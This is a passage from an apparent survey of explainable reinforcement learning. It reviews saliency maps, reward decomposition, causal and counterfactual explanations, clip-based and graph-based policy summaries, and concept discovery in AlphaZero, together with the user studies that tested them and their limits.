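A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input in which the brightest areas are those that affect its output most. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a common way to make one for game-playing agents:

1. The program runs the network on the current screen and records the output.
2. It blurs a small patch of the screen, which removes the detail there.
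3. It runs the network on the altered screen and records how much the output changes.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 across the whole screen and colours each patch by the size of the change.

Blurring a patch at every fifth pixel of an 80 by 80 image takes 256 extra runs of the network. Suppose the value of moving left is 5.0 on the original screen, 3.8 when the ball is blurred and 4.9 when a corner is blurred. The ball then gets an importance of 1.2 and the corner 0.1. The output being compared can come from the policy or the value function, and the two importance maps may differ. For example, an extra life on the screen may raise the expected reward without affecting the best next move.

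Other methods alter the image differently. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four, including one that covers patches completely and one that uses many random masks.

A saliency map is a short explanation because it shows where the network is sensitive but not what it does with the information there. If the map highlights an enemy, the agent could be avoiding it, chasing it or using its position to keep time. A map made by changing one patch at a time can also miss objects that the network uses. If two objects carry the same information, blurring either one alone may not change the output, and both will then look irrelevant.

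People tend to fill these gaps with untested explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps to interpret agents. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hardly testable, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

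Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall. Saliency maps of one agent were bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks are moved sideways, and should reappear in the matching place when the bricks, ball and paddle are mirrored together. Neither happened. These results refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear, but it may still have learned to use a tunnel where one usually opened during training.

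The other two tests used Amidar. The on-screen score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, so the researchers froze it, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, while the brightness of the score hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score affected the agent, which few people would have suspected, but the brightness didn't show how much a given change would hurt. In the last test, the researchers checked an impression from watching the maps that enemies grew brighter as they came closer. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies had practically no effect on their brightness.

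Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but can't confirm them. This seems right, although they tested only two games and chose the type of agent arbitrarily. Their advice suits developers better than operators, because checking a hypothesis by moving the bricks takes time and a simulator.

### Pixels and clothing

Suppose a warehouse robot slows down for workers in yellow safety vests but not for a visitor in a grey coat. The safety officer thinks in terms of clothing, but the robot's network receives only pixels. A saliency map might highlight a worker's chest, but the officer still would not know whether the network responds to the vest, the colour yellow or the shape of a person, because the same pixels belong to all three.

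Atrey and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between changes to pixels and changes to meaningful concepts. Blurring a patch may not change any concept, and it produces images the game would never generate, so the network's response to them may not mean much. They recommend changing the scene instead. In the warehouse, we would give the visitor a vest and check whether the robot slows down.

Changing the scene can also alter more than intended. If the visitor walks to another aisle to fetch the vest, the lighting and the distance to the robot change as well. Atrey and colleagues call such changes "fat-hand" interventions.

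### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition explains an action by the kinds of reward the agent can expect from it. Before training, developers divide the reward into types c, such as points for damaging enemies and penalties for damaging allies. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, give the two sums behind the method:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

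Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The total reward is the sum of the rewards of each type, and an action's value is the sum of its values for each type. The agent learns the value for each type, Q_c, separately but chooses the action with the largest total. The values add up only if they all assume the same future behaviour, so the update target for each type uses the action the whole agent would take next, even if another action would be better for that type alone.

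The can-collecting robot has two types of reward, for cans and for rescues. When its battery is low, the values of searching and recharging split up as follows:

| Action | Cans | Rescues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.5 | −1.2 | 13.3 |
| Recharge | 14.2 | 0 | 14.2 |

Unlike the totals, the separate values show the reason for recharging. Searching would bring in slightly more cans, but the expected penalty for a rescue outweighs that gain.

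The method doesn't show how likely each reward is. In the earlier variant of this example, where rescues are rarer but carry a larger penalty, the values for searching would be 14.7 and −1.0, so a user would see nearly the same bars. The bars also don't show which features of the state led to these values or when the rewards will arrive. Developers have to plan for the method, because an agent that has learned only total values has no separate ones to display.

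### A test with 124 non-experts

Anderson and colleagues tested whether saliency maps and reward bars help people without a background in AI. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

The agent played a simple game inspired by this genre. At each decision point it had to attack one of four areas of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points if it or its allies suffered damage. Each of six reward types had its own neural network.

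To avoid the problem with pixels, the researchers made their saliency maps by changing properties that players would recognise. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a large object small, replaced a city with a fort, or changed an object's health by 30%. This gave five maps for every value the agent computed. With four targets and six reward types, there could be 120 maps for a single decision.

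Each participant was given saliency maps, reward bars, both, or no explanation. Everyone could watch the game and the agent's actions. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice together with any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Each of four basic ideas, such as the aim of maximising the score, was worth 25%, with small additions for finer points and small deductions for errors.

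Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none (p = 0.005). The reward bars probably contributed more than the saliency maps. Everyone who had seen reward bars, taken together, did significantly better than everyone who had not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). With only about 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of either explanation alone.

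The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Eight non-experts, all of whom saw reward bars, discovered a flaw in the agent's values that a developer would want to know about. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming allies even when it was attacking enemies. During training, it had sometimes chosen targets at random, including allies, and its values still included the penalties for such accidents. Because the random choices stopped after training, these predictions were wrong, though the agent still played well.

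The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time:

- At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations had little to add.
- At two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones. No group did better than random guessing.
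- At three more, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At one of these, the simple rule "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health" gave the right answer, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen.

People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The extra information helped them describe the agent after two hours in a laboratory, but it didn't reliably help them predict its next move.

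### Causal chains

Saliency maps and reward bars don't show how an action is supposed to lead to a reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, fill this gap with a graph of causes and effects. They demonstrate the method on a reduced version of the strategy game StarCraft II with nine state variables and four actions:

1. The developers draw the graph by hand. An arrow means that one variable affects another when the agent takes a certain action.
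2. During training, a program uses the agent's recorded steps to estimate how strong each effect is.
3. When someone asks "Why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It reports the beginning and end of this chain and leaves out the middle.
4. For "Why not that action?", it also works out the chain for the alternative and reports only the variables whose values differ.

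Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. In the graph, supply depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. The agent has one depot, and the program calculates that three would be best. The user reads that the agent wants more supply depots because its goal is to destroy units and buildings. This explanation leaves out the army, so a beginner may not see how depots help the agent reach that goal.

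A more serious problem is that the graph omits the policy itself. It describes what actions do in the game, and the explanation assumes that the agent chose its action to produce those effects. The method could therefore present the Amidar agent's memorised turns as attempts to avoid an enemy. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by checking how often their equations predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method can't handle well.

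In their study, 120 people watched clips of the StarCraft II agent and could ask "why" and "why not" questions. The researchers then asked for eight predictions of the agent's next action and gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. The average scores out of 16 were:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
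| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People given the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than those given no explanation and those given the list of variables, but people given the detailed version did not. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8 points, so the people without explanations had learned very little from the clips. Causal explanations raised the average number of correct answers from about 4.2 to 5.5 out of 8. This is a clearer gain in prediction than Anderson and colleagues found, though the agent had only four actions and experts had drawn its graph. The explanations did not significantly increase trust.

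*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends causal explanations of an action to include the next important action it makes possible. For example, an explanation might be that the agent trains marines to enable an attack. The method came from an analysis of 240 explanations people had written about agents, which often referred to a future action. In a study with 90 people, it did significantly better than ordinary causal explanations in one of three scenarios, in which the participant and the agent had to build something together. Participants in that scenario were asked what they should do next, so knowing the agent's next step was especially useful. They answered correctly 81% of the time with the new method, compared with 50% with causal explanations and 46% with no explanation.

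In *CausalXRL* (2026), eight experienced strategy-game players examined causal graphs next to individual game states. The players can point out what is confusing, but eight is too small a sample to measure how much the graphs improve prediction.

### Comparing an action with its alternative

A person who asks why an agent went down often wants to know why it didn't go up. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, answer by comparing the two routes. While the agent trains, separate networks called influence predictors learn how strongly each source of reward affects each part of the environment. For a source c, an influence predictor learns

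U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, b),

where r_c is the reward from that source and the maximum is over the next actions b. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive strength, so a staircase with a penalty for falling has a strong influence on the places near it. Unlike the separate values in reward decomposition, these strengths do not add up to the agent's value, because each predictor assumes the actions that lead most strongly to its own source. The advantage is that developers can train the predictors alongside an ordinary agent without changing it.

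The program simulates the agent's route and the user's alternative, averages each influence along both, and describes the difference in a sentence. For example, it may say that going up passes dangerous blue obstacles and "going down feels safer", where "feels safer" is template wording for a lower average. The sentence leaves out the size of the difference and what the routes have in common. The explanation may also not match the policy. In a simple grid, the combined predictors predicted the agent's actual action in 72% of all cases and 83% of those where at least one influence was strong.

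To test the explanations, the researchers asked 81 people whether an agent would go up or down around some coloured shapes, some of which were dangerous. The first round was rigged so that everyone guessed wrong. Of the people given these explanations, 86% then got both remaining predictions right, compared with 67% of those shown the average values of the two routes, 63% of those shown a heat map of values and 55% of those given no explanation. Each group had only about 20 people, and only the difference between these explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The explanatory sentences also named the dangerous colour, which was exactly what people needed to know, so a hint written by a person, such as "avoid blue", might have worked just as well.

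Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use video to show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Their program, COViz, makes a driving agent take its second-best action once, lets it continue normally for seven steps and displays this path alongside the original. The video doesn't show why the agent prefers one path. The two paths may also differ little, because a car that changes lanes once may change back.

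Amitai and colleagues combined the videos with reward bars and asked people which of two rewards an agent weighed more heavily, such as driving fast or changing lanes. In a study of 115 people, 64% of answers were correct with the combination, compared with 45% with the bars alone, 42% with the videos alone and 31% with clips that had neither. A second study, in which 49 people used all three kinds of explanation, gave similar results. The combination always came last in that study, so practice may have helped, but practice can't explain the first study's results. Yet more than half of the people in the second study liked the combination least. Users' preferences were an equally poor guide to which explanations helped them in the driving study by Tambwekar and Gombolay.

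### Changing the situation

A counterfactual explanation can also keep the policy fixed and describe how the state would have had to differ for the agent to do something else. For example, the robot that recharges when its battery is low would have searched if the battery had been high. Such an explanation gives only a change that would have led to a different action, and leaves out the calculation behind the decision.

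If the policy is a decision tree, it is easy to find a small change that leads to a different action. The method in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* starts with the test closest to the leaf and moves the variable just past its threshold, then checks whether the tree now gives the other action. In one example, the agent has three barracks and the tree tests whether it has more than two. The program changes the action by lowering the number to 1.99, but the number of barracks must be whole, and two would have been enough. The result describes the tree, which may differ from the network it imitates.

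Images are harder, because changing a few pixels may alter the action without producing anything a person would recognise. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) sorts the screens from an agent's play by the action the agent chose. One network then learns to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another, for example from "go left" to "go right". A second network checks whether the new screen looks real and which action it belongs to. The first network must also be able to turn the new screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. For a Pacman agent that takes a detour, the method might remove a ghost and show that the agent would then have gone straight to the pill.

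When Huber and colleagues showed the agents the new screens, the agents took the intended action in only 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method. For two of the three Pacman agents, more than half of the supposed counterfactuals failed to produce the intended action. Part of the problem may be that these agents receive four consecutive frames, whereas the method draws one and copies it four times, which removes all movement.

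The pictures still helped people. Huber and colleagues trained three Pacman agents with different rewards and asked 81 people which objects mattered most to each agent. The average score was 1.65 out of 3 with the new pictures, 1.18 with pictures from the earlier method and 0.8 with the original screens alone. At least 72% of the time, the earlier method's pictures failed to make these agents choose the intended action. The researchers had expected this to lower people's scores, but it didn't. Good scores in such a study are therefore weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

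### A picture of the expected kitchen

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state after an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse network, trained on the agent's recorded experience in reverse order to reconstruct the state before an action. If a user thinks the agent should have picked up the milk, the world model predicts the state after that action. From this prediction, the reverse network produces a picture of the state that should have come before the action. The user can compare this picture with the real situation.

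The reverse network learns to reconstruct earlier states, not to change the agent's choice. Its pictures are therefore most reliable for situations similar to those in training, and they don't show how the policy weighs one feature against another.

The researchers tested the pictures on 70 people who had to find out why an agent failed to make coffee. The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so that knowing how to make coffee in real life would not help. In each of four scenarios, someone had changed the kitchen after training. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, which gives a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw the generated pictures:

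| Change to the kitchen | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an unnecessary object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures more than doubled the share of correct answers without making people slower, but the task suited pictures unusually well. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging kitchen, so a picture of the expected state closely resembled the kitchen before the change. Participants could therefore find the cause largely by spotting what had changed. This would help someone whose robot has stopped because a colleague moved the milk, but the study doesn't show that it would help with an agent that has learned the wrong goal. Participants with pictures also reported more trust in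 the agent, although it had failed to follow the recipe properly in all four scenarios. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could use the pictures to correct an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. A car that brakes might have kept its speed if the car ahead had been five metres further away, if it had itself been driving slightly slower, or if the road had been dry. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 20 ways to change one feature and 190 ways to change two. To choose the smallest change, someone first has to decide how many metres count as much as one kilometre per hour. The smallest change may also be one that nobody can make, such as drying the road.

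*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) prefers changes that the agent can bring about from its current state. Its program searches through sequences of actions and keeps the states in which the agent would choose the action the user asked about. It then favours states the agent can reach in few steps, by actions it is likely to take, and with a high chance that it will still choose that action after any random events along the way. This excludes explanations about the past. In a small game about shooting a dragon, the program might show that the agent would shoot after moving to another row, but not that it would have shot if a tree had never grown there.

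In this game, the search found a counterfactual in 75% of cases. Most failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take. Huber and colleagues' method always produced a state, but only 76% of these states were possible under the game's rules and only 58% led to the desired action.

Gajcin and Dusparic then showed each of 121 people explanations from one of the two methods and asked them to predict the agent's actions in new states. People who had seen reachable counterfactuals were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the other group. The difference is statistically significant but small. The study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much either method helped.

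Neither study found that counterfactuals made people better at choosing an agent for a job. In the Pacman study, participants picked which of two agents should play for them when the goal was to score points or to survive, and the pictures made no significant difference. In the dragon game, people chose between a cheap agent and a fast one. They were right 53% of the time with reachable counterfactuals and 59% with the others, also not a significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that people need to know the game as well as the agent. Many assume that the Pacman agent that survives longest will also score the most, but an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts.

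## Explaining an agent's goals and overall strategy

Someone could read a correct explanation of every move an agent makes and still not know its goal, meaning the rewards it has learned to collect. Suppose Ms. Pacman runs left along a row of dots while a ghost approaches from the right. An agent rewarded for eating dots would do this, and so would one rewarded for staying alive. A saliency map could highlight the dots and the ghost in both cases. The two agents would behave differently only in other situations, such as when the last dots lie next to a ghost.

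An agent's strategy is a pattern in how it acts across many situations, including some that haven't come up yet. A global explanation is meant to show people this pattern, which they would otherwise have to work out from explanations of individual actions.

### Guessing the goal in Ms. Pacman

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested how well people can infer a goal from different kinds of explanation. They trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward:

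- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each pill and for each ghost caught while it is blue.
- Survive: 0.5 points for each step without losing a life.
- Lose a life: −0.5 points for each step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Each question showed one game situation with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and asked which of the four goals the agent had. The researchers recruited 100 people online, who each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the goal, from 1 to 5:

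| Explanation | Correct answers | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects in each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped people identify all four goals more often than chance, with accuracies from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The expected rewards helped people recognise the agent that tried to lose a life (50.5%), but this was the only goal with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the minus sign. Their accuracy with expected rewards was close to chance for the other three goals.

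The sentence about the next action seemed to work for the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5% correct). But people answered "survive" to 36% of all questions with this explanation, so part of that success probably reflects a general belief that agents want to stay alive. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suspect that the parts of the screen people consider important for a given goal differ from the parts the network relies on.

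Participants were often confident when they were wrong. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers based on saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were correct. Of the 48 "very confident" answers based on descriptions of the next action, 21% were correct. Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between how well people felt they understood and how accurate they were, for any of the four kinds of explanation. People rated descriptions of the next action almost as highly for understanding as videos, though the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave expected rewards the lowest ratings, but these led to the second-highest accuracy.

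The test was harder than an operator's job in one respect, because participants saw only one situation per question and typically finished the whole survey in 14 minutes. Some wrote that they found the explanations or the task confusing. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals badly. A bigger gap in the study is that nobody saw an ordinary clip of the agent playing on from the situation they were asked about, so the video may have done best simply because it let people watch the agent for longer.

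### Choosing a few revealing clips

Even if watching an agent helps people understand it, someone has to choose which moments to show. A recording of a self-driving car on an empty motorway shows very little about how it handles roadworks. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called HIGHLIGHTS that picks clips by how much the choice of action matters. It rates a state's importance by the difference in value between the best and worst actions. VIPER weights states the same way when it fits a decision tree. For the can-collecting robot, this difference is larger when the battery is low, so a one-clip summary would show the robot going home to recharge.

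In its original form, the method works as follows:

1. The program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and calculates the importance of each state.
2. It keeps the five most important states seen so far. A new state replaces the least important of the five if it scores higher.
3. It stores each of these states as a clip of 40 steps, ten of which come after the important moment.
4. After choosing a state, it skips the next 50 so that clips don't overlap.

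The five clips may still all show versions of the same scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares a new state only with the most similar one already in the summary, so a less important but different scene can keep its place.

In two early experiments, with 40 and 48 people, participants watched clips of two Ms. Pacman agents and said which one played better. They were right more often with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, and more often still with its variant that chose more diverse clips.

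This measure of importance had to be changed to work for deep networks on the Atari version of the game, which has nine actions. Some of them overlap, such as "left" and "up-left", and two of the three agents hardly used certain actions, so the values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. Huber and colleagues therefore measured the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. However, if "left" and "up-left" have the same effect, this difference is close to zero even when going right would be fatal.

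The main study tested whether clips work better with saliency maps laid over them. The three agents had learned from different rewards. One used the normal score, one earned points only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants saw either important or random clips, with or without saliency maps. They described each agent's strategy, picked the objects that mattered most to it, and chose which of two agents should play on their behalf for a bonus.

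People who saw the important clips did better at both tasks and were more satisfied. The saliency maps helped some people notice what an agent relied on, but in most cases they made no significant difference. One possible reason is that the maps depended too little on the network's last layers, which turn what the network has detected into values for particular actions. The map for "left" could therefore look much like the map for "right".

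Selecting clips by importance is of limited use for oversight because importance depends on the agent's own value estimates. If an agent wrongly expects every action in a dangerous situation to turn out well, the method rates that situation as unimportant and leaves it out. The clips also come only from games the agent has played. Clips of the Amidar agent's normal games would have shown it escaping into side streets, with no hint that it would stand still on a slightly changed board.

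### Showing how a policy has changed

Operators often already know an agent and need to find out how an update has changed it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a board with lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its actions. The program then switched to whichever of a small set of trained policies best matched the corrections. The researchers told participants that the update could make the agent worse.

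Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched both policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group learned only that the policy had been updated.

When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference kept the old policy 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. The second group was good at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but this encouraged them to accept updates that made it worse on other boards. Satisfaction with the explanations was about the same in all groups that saw a comparison.

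The method would be difficult to use in practice because the program needs both policies' true scores to find the most revealing board. A program with that information could simply report which policy is better. In most real tasks nobody has a complete measure of what the user wants, so developers would have to search instead for boards on which the policies behave differently. The largest difference can also be misleading. An update that helps slightly on 17 boards but fails badly on one would look like a failure, even if the user never encounters that board.

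### Graphs of what the agent does next

A policy graph shows the general pattern of an agent's behaviour, which viewers of clips have to infer from examples. The graph's nodes are abstract states, each of which groups many similar situations, and its arrows show the probability that the agent moves from one state to another.

For the can-collecting robot, the graph needs only two nodes, one for high battery and one for low. When the battery is high, the robot searches, which leaves the battery high 70% of the time and low 30%. When the battery is low, the robot always recharges and returns to the high-battery node. The graph also shows that, over the long run, the battery is high in about 77% of steps.

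The result depends on how someone groups the situations. Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a junction when it carries a parcel and right when it does not. A graph that ignores parcels would show the robot turning left half the time, which makes it look random even though it follows a fixed rule. Adding features fixes this but makes the graph larger.

Graphs grow especially quickly when several agents work together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) proposes a more compact summary for teams whose members act independently. It records only which agents completed each task and which tasks had to come first. Suppose robot 1 completes task A and then C, robot 2 completes B, C and D, and robot 3 completes A and D. The method draws an arrow from each task to the next one on the same robot's list, then deletes the arrow from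 A to D because the path from A through C to D already shows that order. No path leads from A to B or from B to A, so a reader can see that their order is unknown.

In a warehouse simulation with four robots and 19 tasks, the diagrams had 20 nodes, while the policy graphs for the same team had 1,274. This comparison is rather unfair, because the policy graphs covered 100 runs of the simulation and each diagram covered only one. In a rescue simulation with nine agents, each of the 100 runs produced a different diagram, so a single diagram is little help in predicting what the team will do next time.

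In a study by Boggess and colleagues, twenty people answered questions about a team, such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with policy graphs. The researchers had converted the diagrams into a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules, and showed the three most frequent plans, so the result supports the content of the summaries more than the diagram format. Participants rated the two kinds of summary about equally, apart from a slightly higher score for completeness.

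In a second study, 21 people received sentences that distinguished what must happen before a task from what may have to happen. They predicted the team's behaviour better with these sentences than with ones that left out the uncertain conditions. Such sentences could become very long. In the warehouse, the program found 153 conditions for one type of question and could not confirm any of them.

### Lessons with tests and mistakes

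Another approach is to teach people a policy like a school subject, with examples that get gradually harder. The thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* does this for simulated robots whose reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken and mud crossed. The learner has to infer the weights from the robot's routes.

A route rules out some weights because it has to be at least as good as every alternative. If μ lists how much of each feature a route collects and w lists the weights, then

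w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and an extra m points for each mud square it crosses. In one example, it takes six steps around the mud instead of four steps through one mud square. The formula gives −6 ≥ −4 − m, so m is at least 2. In another example, it takes four steps through one mud square instead of eight steps around it. Now −4 − m ≥ −8, so m is at most 4. A learner who has seen both examples knows that m is between 2 and 4. If the short route crossed two mud squares and the detour took six extra steps, the robot would lose between 4 and 8 points for the mud or 6 points for the extra steps, so the learner could not predict which route it would choose.

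The lessons introduce one such trade-off at a time. After a few demonstrations, learners draw the route they expect in a new layout, and anyone who gets it wrong sees the correct route next to their own. The thesis adds a technique from mathematics teaching. One group saw a wrong route, based on the most common mistake in an earlier study, and explained the error before correcting it. A second group drew the route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only drew it. The robots' worlds used plain symbols, such as yellow squares for mud, so people couldn't rely on what they knew about real mud.

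The study had 39 participants, of whom 30 returned for another test a day or so later. The results supported none of its six hypotheses. The wrong examples did not significantly improve predictions on either test, people's sense of understanding, or how much they remembered. The abstract nevertheless concludes that the new techniques improve retention, because the two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly by the second test while the control group got worse. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for the cost of mistakes). Five of the 13 people in the group that explained only their own reasoning didn't return, and the eight who did may have been the more motivated ones.

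In their written explanations, most people reasoned about the costs of different features rather than copying earlier routes, and these people generally made the best predictions. This suggests that learners try to work out a robot's goal even when their task is only to predict its route. It is still unclear whether teaching others to reason this way would help, because people who are good at such puzzles may reason like this anyway.

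### Chess concepts that people did not have

In the lessons about mud and steps, learners already understood every feature and only had to find its weight. An agent may also use concepts that people lack, and then even a very short explanation could fail. AlphaZero is a good test case because it plays chess at a superhuman level. Much of what its network represents is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations (the numbers it computes for a position), although the network was trained without human games.

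Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that are not familiar and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They represent a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they use AlphaZero's own search, which compares possible continuations of a game. Let z⁺ be the activations along the continuation AlphaZero prefers and z⁻ those along a worse one. The program looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries that satisfies

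v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the two continuations. The concept is then something that the better plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

This produces many candidates, most of them useless. To filter them, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions for a concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions, tested it on others, and discarded the concept if the student didn't learn. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether the direction v was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

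Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
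| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The overall share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these results imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation.

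Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it can't support much more than that. With only about four puzzles per concept, small differences in difficulty could greatly affect the results. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers ruled out a similar problem for the AI student by also training it on unrelated positions, which helped it less, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

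One of the puzzles shows why size was not the obstacle. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king enough that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade that chess players normally avoid. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. This explanation is short, but finding the move requires treating a small weakness as more important than the most valuable piece.

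Even the researchers can't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied it improved from zero of four correct to two of four, so people may be able to use a concept that nobody can put into words. But the players in the study were among the strongest in the world, and an ordinary operator might learn nothing from the same examples.

### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

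Most of the methods above infer a strategy from behaviour. Researchers have also looked for an agent's plans directly in its network, most thoroughly for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push against a wall can make a level unsolvable. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

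The agent uses a network called DRC, which has about 1.29 million weights and three layers. It runs through the layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps a grid of activations that matches the squares of the board, with 32 activations per square in the layer's memory. Nobody gave the agent the rules of the game or a method for planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether these activations contain the agent's future moves. For every square, they asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. They fitted a linear probe, a very simple model that computes a score for each answer k,

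score_k = w_k · g,

where g holds the 32 activations for that square and w_k holds 32 fitted weights. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

With only 160 weights, such a probe is too simple to solve the puzzle itself. Probes of the same kind did far worse when they received the board instead of the activations, so the information had to come from the network's own computation. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and then switched to a longer one.

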